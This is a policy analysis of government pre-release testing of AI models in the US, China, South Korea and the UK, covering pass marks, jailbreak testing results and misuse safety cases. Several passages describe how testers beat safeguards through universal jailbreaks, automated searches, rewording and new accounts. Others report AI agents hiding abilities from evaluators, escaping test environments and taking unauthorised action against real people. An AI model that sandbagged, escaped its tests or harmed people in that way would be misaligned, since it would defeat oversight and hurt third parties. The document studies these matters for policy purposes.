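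That second reason has some merit. If a new model can find flaws in American networks, it makes sense to fix those flaws before more people, even friendly ones, get access to the model. But the request would also have removed or delayed an outside check when CAISI's own findings were no longer public.

According to Politico, as summarised in the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), the companies did not object, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1. Neither company was legally required to comply.

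The administration soon reversed itself. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Two days later Conner still listed sharing with foreign governments among the framework's open questions. Britain has its access back, but only at the discretion of the White House, which could withdraw it.

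### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest case that the government's steps together create a licensing system, though he accepts that no single step does. He argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had every reason to treat a government request as an order.

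The argument also has support on the right, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank more sympathetic to the administration's technology policy. Its author had predicted that the executive order would lead to involuntary preapproval, and by 26 June considered the prediction proven. The essay's main complaint is that nobody, apparently including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval.

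The administration points to section 3(c), which expressly rules out a licensing requirement, and still calls the framework voluntary. According to Sacks, the government imposed the export controls reluctantly, as a last resort against one company that had refused to fix a serious flaw. The controls also rested on a different legal authority from the order, and the government lifted them within three weeks.

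The Fable case is rather weak evidence that the government punishes companies for staying out of the scheme. The dispute was about a specific failure of the safeguards on a model already on sale, so Anthropic did not lose access to its market for refusing a test before release. Conner concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

The release of GPT-5.6 is stronger evidence. OpenAI had a launch date, but it held back at the government's request until the government was satisfied. A company would behave in much the same way under a licensing law, although a law would normally set out the criteria, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. However, the public evidence comes mostly from June and July, before the framework existed. The framework may have made reviews more predictable for the companies that have read it, but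 outsiders cannot tell.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration that accepts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejects the Democratic National Committee. There is no sign that this has happened, but if it did, there would be no published criteria to show that the decision was wrong. Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon in court for months before the export controls, and some observers see the controls as part of that dispute. In Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one commentator calls the result "the worst version" of a licensing regime because it is arbitrary and acts only after release.

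Anthropic does not object to licensing in principle. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Both sides of the Fable dispute could therefore agree that the government should sometimes stop a release, but they differ over who must produce the evidence and whether anyone else may see it.

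### Independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) makes the most concrete proposal for repairing the scheme. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake.

The Federation proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centers as assessors. These are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a center run by MITRE. They already have secure facilities and staff with experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

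This would be a cheap but limited improvement. The research centers are independent of the AI companies but rely on government funding, so they are better placed to correct a technical error at the NSA than to resist political pressure. They would also have to fit their assessment into a 30-day window that is already short. Unless their task were widened, they would be checking a measure of hacking ability, not whether a model's safeguards work.

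### What Congress could do

According to the Congressional Research Service, the basic choice for Congress is whether to keep relying on voluntary cooperation or to require tests of some models before release. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, an existing bill, would require certain AI systems to be evaluated before deployment. The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act also covers security testing of frontier models. Conner describes two more recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address the problem.

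None of these has become law, and any bill not passed before the new Congress meets on 3 January will have to be reintroduced. Conner wants the new Congress to hold hearings on the Fable and GPT-5.6 decisions if the old one does not. He then wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. The government would have to disclose any use of the power, the company could challenge the restriction in court, and Congress could perhaps override it. Legislators would still have to decide what evidence justifies a restriction, which the executive order leaves to a classified benchmark.

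## What do China and South Korea require?

China has published the scores it expects of public AI services since 2024, whereas the US government keeps its benchmark for hacking ability classified. China's test mostly concerns unlawful and politically sensitive content, and a service could pass even if nobody had asked it about pathogens or malware. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of very large models to assess and reduce risks but sets no pass mark.

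### Filing a service in China

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which apply to services offered to the public. According to *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026), a provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC if its service has "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization". Those phrases are broad enough to cover most public chatbots.

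In February 2024, the standards committee TC260 set out the details of the assessment in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, this document sets the standard for the assessment that Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps the same pass marks. The "T" in its number means it is formally a recommendation, but its stated purposes include supporting the filing process. Companies subject to the assessment, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, helped draft the national standard.

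Under TC260-003, a provider can assess itself or hire someone else to do it. The provider records whether it conforms to each provision, attaches evidence and submits the report when it files. If it assesses itself, its legal representative, the manager responsible for the safety assessment and the manager responsible for the legal part must all sign. A provider that builds on another company's model must use a model that the CAC already has on file.

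### The pass marks

The main tests are these:

| What the provider tests | Minimum material | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
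| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed types of risk. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable when people judge them, and at least 90% when software such as keyword filters does. The provider also has to update the question banks at least once a month.

The third test prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses all sensitive questions. The test questions must cover subjects including China's political system, history, beliefs and "heroic martyrs", and the model must answer nearly all of them. GovAI's proposal for biological safeguards includes a similar check.

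Suppose two companies test their chatbots, and both have acceptable training data. The first chatbot gives 930 acceptable answers out of 1,000 when people judge them and 945 when software does. It refuses 288 of the 300 forbidden questions (96%) and 12 of the 300 permitted ones (4%), so it passes.

The second chatbot is more cautious. It gives 980 acceptable answers by either method and refuses 299 of the forbidden questions, but it also refuses 24 (8%) of the permitted ones. It therefore fails, although it produces far less forbidden content than the first. Its developer has to loosen the filters until the chatbot refuses no more than 15 permitted questions.

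A service that fails a requirement isn't automatically kept off the market. Under TC260-003, the provider explains why it fell short, and it can argue that a different measure achieves the same effect or describe how it plans to comply. The report then concludes that the service meets the requirements "partially". Neither document requires the CAC to reject such a service, so the regulator has some discretion. The national standard includes the 90% mark in its main text but gives the two refusal rates only in an appendix of reference methods.

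### What the questions are about

The first eight of the 31 risks are violations of "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the country's image, separatism, promoting terrorism, pornography and false information. The next nine are forms of discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The bank of questions that a model should refuse has to cover only the first 17 risks.

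None of the 31 categories is specifically about weapons or hacking. A careful provider could put questions about pathogens under terrorism, national security or the catch-all category for other content prohibited by law. But a provider could also satisfy the standard by filling its terrorism quota with requests for extremist slogans.

TC260-003 mentions malicious use once, in a sentence that tells providers to "focus on security risks" such as the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But the sentence is in chapter 4, and the assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8, so providers don't have to show that they acted on it. The national standard leaves the sentence out.

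The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated both documents, mostly chose "safety" because the documents mainly discuss accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse. The Chinese test was therefore not designed mainly to address malicious use.

### Would a passing model resist a determined attacker?

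The pass marks are averages across all risks, so adding more questions about weapons would not be enough. A question bank of the minimum size, 2,000, needs only 50 questions on terrorism, so about 25 will appear in a sample of 1,000. A model that answered all 25 unacceptably, and everything else well, would score 97.5%. In the refusal test, terrorism might account for 20 questions out of 500, or about 12 in a sample of 300. A model that answered all 12 and refused the rest would still pass, with a refusal rate of 96%.

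The pass marks also describe how a model responds when someone asks each question once. An attacker can reword a refused request and try again. If a model refused 95% of the time and each attempt were independent, 20 attempts would give the attacker a 64% chance of at least one answer. The real chance could be lower, because some requests may never work, or higher, because an attacker can learn from each refusal.

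Account suspensions help somewhat. Under TC260-003, a provider should act against a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, five attempts would still give an attacker about a 23% chance of at least one success, and the attacker might have more than one account. Requests disguised as harmless may not be counted. The national standard keeps suspension but lets the provider choose how many attempts trigger it.

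The provider writes its own questions too. The national standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but doesn't require the final assessment to use questions the model has never seen. A high score may therefore show only that the model has learned to handle those questions. The banks don't have to contain jailbreaks either. Providers must separately monitor for "malicious input attacks", but an assessor checks this by reading the provider's documents and logs, not by trying such attacks.

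A higher pass mark would not solve these problems. Even if a model refused all 300 forbidden questions, its true failure rate on similar questions could plausibly be as high as 1%. Regulators would learn even less about how it handles questions that a skilled attacker designed to get around the filters.

The pass marks make more sense for the CAC's own purpose. A regulator needs an average to know how often ordinary users will see forbidden content, and a small company can find out in advance what score it needs. Such a test could also catch a model with almost no safeguards. But CSET, in its introduction to the national standard, questions how enforceable the standard's stricter measures are, given the intense competition and rapid release of new models in China.

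### Weapons and hacking in the governance frameworks

China's official discussion of malicious use is mostly in a separate series of non-binding documents. TC260 and China's computer emergency response center released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, under the CAC's guidance. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the framework as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern AI model inevitably includes knowledge with both peaceful and military uses.

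That framework refers to a loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Extremist groups and terrorists might obtain this knowledge through AI systems that retrieve information. The framework proposes, among other remedies, excluding sensitive material in these fields from the training data. This could reduce a model's capabilities, so it supports a claim of inability better than another filter would. A regulator would still need a capability evaluation to check whether the exclusion worked, since a model might piece the knowledge together from ordinary biology or look it up online.

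The framework also calls for a system for assessing AI safety. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would, and they note that TC260 drafted a plan for the necessary standards within four months of the first framework. But they also say that controlling political content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far, and that China lags behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks.

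The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September and gives hacking more attention. It describes how AI lets attackers carry out complex operations with instructions in ordinary language, and how they might build and spread autonomous cyberweapons. It also covers models that hide their abilities from evaluators or break out of test environments into real systems. It adds that people may remove the safeguards from open models, and that the developer cannot repair every copy.

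Framework 3.0 isn't law either. But Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, says in an interview in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a standard for judging companies. A company that ignored it might therefore have trouble with the CAC even without breaking a specific rule.

Chinese officials acknowledge that their tests have gaps. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), by the state media outlet 央广网, Wang Zhiwei of a CAC technical center said that China urgently needs regular professional testing of AI guardrails. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Spot checks would improve testing if regulators used their own test questions.

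Chinese authorities have also begun building a state-led safety benchmark for AI models, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). Chen mentions only concerns about data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), so the benchmark may do little to measure whether models help people with weapons.

Outsiders have little evidence of what Chinese companies test beyond these requirements. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results by launch. The companies may have tested many more privately, and the count may not include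 filings with the CAC. For now, foreign governments that want to know how well a Chinese model resists misuse mostly have to test it themselves, as the United States has done.

Chinese courts could give developers another reason to keep good evidence. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that a recent opinion from the Supreme People's Court makes the provider of a generative AI service liable for harm only if it was at fault. The official commentary adds that developers and providers owe a greater duty of care when their systems are more autonomous. A provider would presumably cite its filing as evidence of care. If a court accepted that, the test's narrow coverage would matter more, because a provider could pass the test without having looked for the danger that caused the harm.

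### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 sets out its safety duties for very large models, and the implementing decree applies them to systems trained with 10^26 operations or more. California and New York use the same figure.

The company responsible for such a system must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life. It must also have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and it must submit the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative to submit the results.

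Article 32 doesn't specifically require every company to assess the risks of weapons or cyber-attacks, and it doesn't require the ministry to approve a model before release. A company could file a thorough assessment of bias and privacy and say little about malicious use. The ministry can give more detail on how companies should comply, and that detail would be the obvious place to require evidence about pathogens or hacking.

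South Korea's duty to reduce risks goes further than California's SB 53, which would let the hypothetical developer of the 40% model release it without filters. The South Korean ministry could argue that the company had identified a serious risk and done nothing to reduce it. It could investigate and order the company to correct the problem, though the Act sets no figure for how much reduction is enough.

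The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. In this area, it applies to a company that disobeys a corrective order, not to one that files a poor assessment. The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, so fines could begin in late January 2027 at the earliest.

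## What have government testers found?

By December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 leading models and found a way past the safeguards of every system it tried to break. Breaking the best-defended models now takes experts hours instead of minutes, at least for requests about biological weapons. Developers have fixed many of the weaknesses that government testers reported. No public account describes testers stopping a release.

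### Testing by invitation

The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model. Its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary and says both companies provided unpublished tools and details of their safeguards. The institute says it expanded a partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began one with Microsoft in May 2026. Companies agree partly because they get skilled attackers, with government knowledge of weapons and hacking, to test their models before criminals try to misuse them.

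OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the institute received when it tested the company's biological safeguards between May and August 2025. The tests covered GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI gave the testers:

- unreleased prototypes of its safeguards
- versions of the model with some guardrails removed
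- its internal policy on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations
- tests with some defences switched off, so that they could probe the others separately

OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. A criminal would have none of these advantages. The monitor's reasoning can show testers why an attempt failed, and they can compare a jailbroken answer with one from a model without guardrails.

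Anthropic gave similar help to the British institute and to CAISI. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers could work on models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. They also saw live scores from Anthropic's classifiers, the AI filters that look for jailbreaks.

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe a cycle in which the testers report a weakness, the developer fixes it and the testers try again. OpenAI's staff met the institute about once a week, and Anthropic was in daily contact during critical phases. Neither account gives the number of days of testing before a particular launch.

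NIST had suggested this kind of access in AI 800-1. A criminal would not have it, so the hours testers spent are a poor estimate of how long a real attack would take. They are more useful for comparing systems, provided the testers had similar access to each.

### From minutes to hours

The main public source is the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. Its testers found universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across a range of malicious requests, for every system they tested. The answers these attacks extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

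The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first one's biological safeguards, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second one's took about 40 times the effort, with more than seven hours of work and a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

This is progress, but it comes from one pair of unnamed systems, which may have different developers. Some other recent systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, and some answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, put the effort needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

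More capable models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. In the institute's comparison, scores on a science benchmark accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance. The institute attributes most of the difference to how much work companies put into their defences. A regulator therefore can't assume that the newest model is the best protected.

Seven hours is only one working day. That would deter many novices, but a criminal group could pay someone to do the work, and others could reuse the jailbreak until the developer blocked it. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can replace expert labour with computing time, expert hours will become a less useful measure.

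The institute adds that getting an answer from a model doesn't show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it. Its own uplift study suggests that models do give non-experts some real help with planning. Non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues showed that carrying out a protocol is still much harder than writing one.

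### Joint tests with the United States

In late 2024, the British and American institutes published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2025 they moved on to testing safeguards with repeated attacks.

For ChatGPT Agent, government testers started with an older model, o3, and an earlier version of the defences. Over four rounds they found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the new product. OpenAI says in its system card that it patched all seven and would share the updated system with the testers, so they had not yet reported on the patched version when the card came out.

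OpenAI also chose the biological questions that the testers tried to get answered. This makes rounds easier to compare, but the testers could miss a weakness on a topic that OpenAI had not thought to include.

FAR.AI, a private tester, tested ChatGPT Agent for 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial weaknesses, none of which got through every layer of defence. A regulator who had seen only that result would have had a much more favourable view of the defences. Some of the difference may come from the versions tested, but the British testers could also see the monitor's reasoning and policy, which probably helped them a good deal.

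By the end of the summer the British institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. The company changed its code, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its classifiers. According to OpenAI, the institute judged that the full set of safeguards had become substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one.

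Both governments also tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not similar ones. The testers kept finding weaknesses after release. Anthropic doesn't say how many jailbreaks the testers found or how many hours it took to find them, so its results can't be compared with OpenAI's.

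CAISI separately found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent after its release. An attacker could have used them to control computers the agent could access and impersonate its user on other websites. The full attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The attack would have targeted the product's users, so it falls outside malicious use as defined here, but the fix shows how quickly a company can repair a model it hosts itself.

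### GPT-5.6 and the hacking safeguards

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 as highly capable in both hacking and biology. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the British institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, including finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them. The jailbreaks did not appear to reduce the model's hacking ability.

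OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks, then launched the model publicly in July 2026, although the institute expected more testing to reveal similar ones.

The progress on biology had evidently not carried over to hacking. OpenAI's own figures are consistent with this. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the risky biology cases but only 80.6% of the hacking cases. Hacking is probably harder to police because many harmless users, such as people repairing software, ask similar questions.

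OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the defences. That result covers only one attack, which OpenAI already knew about, while the institute's experts kept finding new ones.

An independent comparison was also more favourable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, estimated the cost of jailbreaking four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, and Claude Fable 5 withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. It did jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the estimated cost varied more than a hundredfold across the four models.

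The institute's result and FAR.AI's can both be right, because the institute again had inside access to the defences and the system it attacked may have differed from the one on sale. For a regulator, the leaderboard is better evidence about ordinary attackers, while the institute's result is better for attackers who have learned how the defences work.

OpenAI has since reported that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests don't measure how long the institute's experts would need to get past Astra's full defences.

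### Tests of Chinese models

Government testers don't need a developer's permission to examine a model that anyone can download. CAISI has assessed Chinese models this way, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it judged to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release in November 2025.

CAISI's later report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 also covered safeguards. The model would help develop software exploits, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. CAISI found it potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models, though this resistance matters little once people run their own copy.

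The two governments jointly tested Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for publishing the weights. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

K3 was still well behind the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2 averaged 11. In another test, on 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, which was the most serious outcome. The best models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

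K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulation had no defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and contained an attack route that its designers had deliberately included. The testers concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

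The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with safeguards on. A criminal who can't jailbreak a leading American model might therefore get more help from K3, even though K3 is less capable.

The UK AI Security Institute has also measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute argues that strong safeguards on the best models can still delay widespread misuse and give defenders time to prepare, though by these figures they would have only a few months in the case of hacking.

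### Did the tests change any release?

Government testing has clearly changed the safeguards on publicly released models, but evidence that it has affected whether or when developers release them is much harder to find.

GPT-5.6 is the closest case. OpenAI kept testing the safeguards during the limited preview, but it said it held the preview because the US government requested it, and it did not cite the British findings. Claude Fable 5 went offline only after its release, because of a jailbreak that reportedly came from Amazon.

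Some delays may have gone unannounced, but the published pattern is easy to explain. The testers report to a company that decides for itself whether to release, and a patch costs it far less than a postponed launch. The testers also have no agreed standard to cite. The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested by December 2025, so if one were enough to block a release, none of those systems could have come out as they were.

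### Doubts about the testing

OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that testers found in ChatGPT Agent. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on AI Lab Watch, a blog that scrutinises AI companies' safety claims, argues that it is now unclear how hard it is to find more. The only good way to find out is to attack the repaired system again. With GPT-5.6, every such round produced new jailbreaks, which suggests that the concern was justified.

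According to the blog, banning users is also unlikely to work, because they will probably open several accounts. OpenAI relies on bans to stop attackers who need many attempts, and says it has measures against people who return under another account. It also sent two days of its red-teamers' traffic to its enforcement staff, who banned every active tester. This is decent evidence that the company notices persistent attackers, but it doesn't show whether they could return after being banned.

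Testers may also get too little time before a launch. So far this has mattered less for safeguards than one might expect, because the AI Security Institute often gets past them within hours. It would matter much more if a team found nothing in a short test. Short tests can also understate what a model can do. The institute found in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent can use changes its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve.

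The companies reply that testing should not be tied to a launch date. OpenAI says ongoing work can go deeper than a single evaluation before release, and Anthropic says such work lets outsiders learn a system well enough to find more complex weaknesses. Both are probably right, but a promise to keep testing after launch does not show that the model is safe to launch.

Publication is the weaker part of the system. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The full report does not name the models in its comparisons of safeguards, so a hospital choosing between two chatbots cannot tell which one's safeguards an expert broke in 10 minutes. The institute has published evaluations of the hacking ability of named models, including GPT-5.5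 and Claude Mythos Preview. Most public information about the safeguards of named American models comes from the companies' own documents.

There are good reasons to withhold the details of a jailbreak that still works. Publishing the model's name and how many hours testers took to break it would reveal much less, and FAR.AI already publishes a ranking. The institute may also worry that a company it embarrassed would stop inviting it to test its models, though OpenAI did publish the unflattering GPT-5.6 result.

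Companies also have some reason for caution. During a routine hacking evaluation at the institute in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and investigated why Claude Mythos 5 had attempted one of the attacks. In October it described changes to its security and said more work remained. A developer could fairly ask to see those changes before providing another model without safeguards.

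### Beyond voluntary access

Voluntary access can disappear quickly, as Britain learned in September 2026 when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American reviewers go first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government still wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces dedicated legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight.

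That agreement is the Manchester Compact, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed on 30 November for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out its four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should have confidence that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

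The aim about independent experts could give testers a right of access, or it could just describe what the institute already does by invitation. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these may clarify which is meant. Burnham also offered the institute's services to AI companies and other countries. The latest budget added £500 million for projects including testing frontier models and improving cyber defences.

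Burnham's main worry is that people will lose control of AI systems that improve themselves, so the compact may contain little about malicious use. The institute had told him in a letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

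In a separate effort led by France, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, a pledge of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web reports that the pledge sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Its wording also appears to let a company decide when a test is appropriate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but all three already had testing agreements with governments. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

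Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs support from both the United States and China. American support matters most for testing before release, because Britain's early access to models depends on the White House. Chinese support would matter for models like Kimi K3, which the British and American testers examined only after its release.

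## How much evidence is enough?

A tester can refute the claim that a model resists misuse only if the claim specifies the attacker, the kind of harm, the amount of effort and the acceptable level of risk. Clymer and colleagues specify these for a hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their attacker has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm in one particular way. The developer claims that its model, with safeguards in place, adds less than a stated amount to the harm expected from such attackers each year.

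A safety case breaks a claim like this into smaller ones, until each rests on a test result or an expert's judgement. In the example, the developer has to argue that its test requests resemble a real attacker's, that its red team is more competent than the average attacker, that the model behaves the same way in use as in tests, and that the company will fix a dangerous weakness within a month. If any of these claims is false, the conclusion no longer follows, so critics know which claims to check. Several of these claims rest only on "expert assessment".

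### From red-team hours to expected harm

The developer first has experts write harmful requests that cover the steps an attacker would take to cause the harm. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them. Each answer gets a score from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards). The developer records how many requests each red-teamer has gotten the model to answer after each hour of work.

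Account bans need a separate test, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test they keep their accounts, but the developer adds time to their score whenever the system would have banned them. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts estimate the effect of methods that would be illegal to try.

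The next step turns this delay into risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* calculates the expected harm in a year as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. In this model, safeguards only delay attackers. An attacker who would have had a 5% chance of success after 30 days still reaches 5%, but later.

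This example uses invented figures. Suppose 20 novices a year start an attempt, and each would have a 5% chance of success after 30 days of work with a model that has no safeguards. If 40% of them would persist that long, there would be 20 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.4 successes a year. The red team finds that getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days. If only 10% of the novices would persist for 90 days, the figure falls to 0.1. Suppose it would be 0.04 if nobody had the model. The protected model then adds 0.06 successes a year, and if each success killed 1,000 people, that would be 60 expected deaths a year. The developer compares this with the limit it set beforehand.

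The red team measured only the 60 days. The other inputs come from capability tests and experts' estimates, and some of them greatly affect the result. If 20% of attackers rather than 10% would persist for 90 days, the expected deaths rise from 60 to 160. A red team can't measure how long terrorists would persist. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and argue that it is still generally more helpful than no model. That seems right, provided the developer publishes the inputs so that critics can change them.

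### What 300 failed attacks can show

Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts to get a harmful answer and every one fails. If the true chance of success were 1% per attempt, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. After n attempts with no successes, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/n.

Real attackers might make 10,000 attempts in a year. If each had a 1% chance of success, about 100 would succeed, so a model could pass every test and still give about 100 harmful answers a year. To bring that possible total down to one, the red team would need to fail about 30,000 times in a row.

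Bans reduce the number of attempts. Suppose the 10,000 attempts would come from 500 people making 20 each. If the developer bans everyone after five attempts, 2,500 attempts remain and the upper bound falls to 25 successes. If half of those people open one new account and get another five attempts, the bound rises to about 38. The developer's staff can also catch an attacker after a success by monitoring conversations. If they spot four in five of those 38 successes in time to cut the user off, about eight remain. A novice who got one of those eight answers would still need many others, and a laboratory, to make a weapon.

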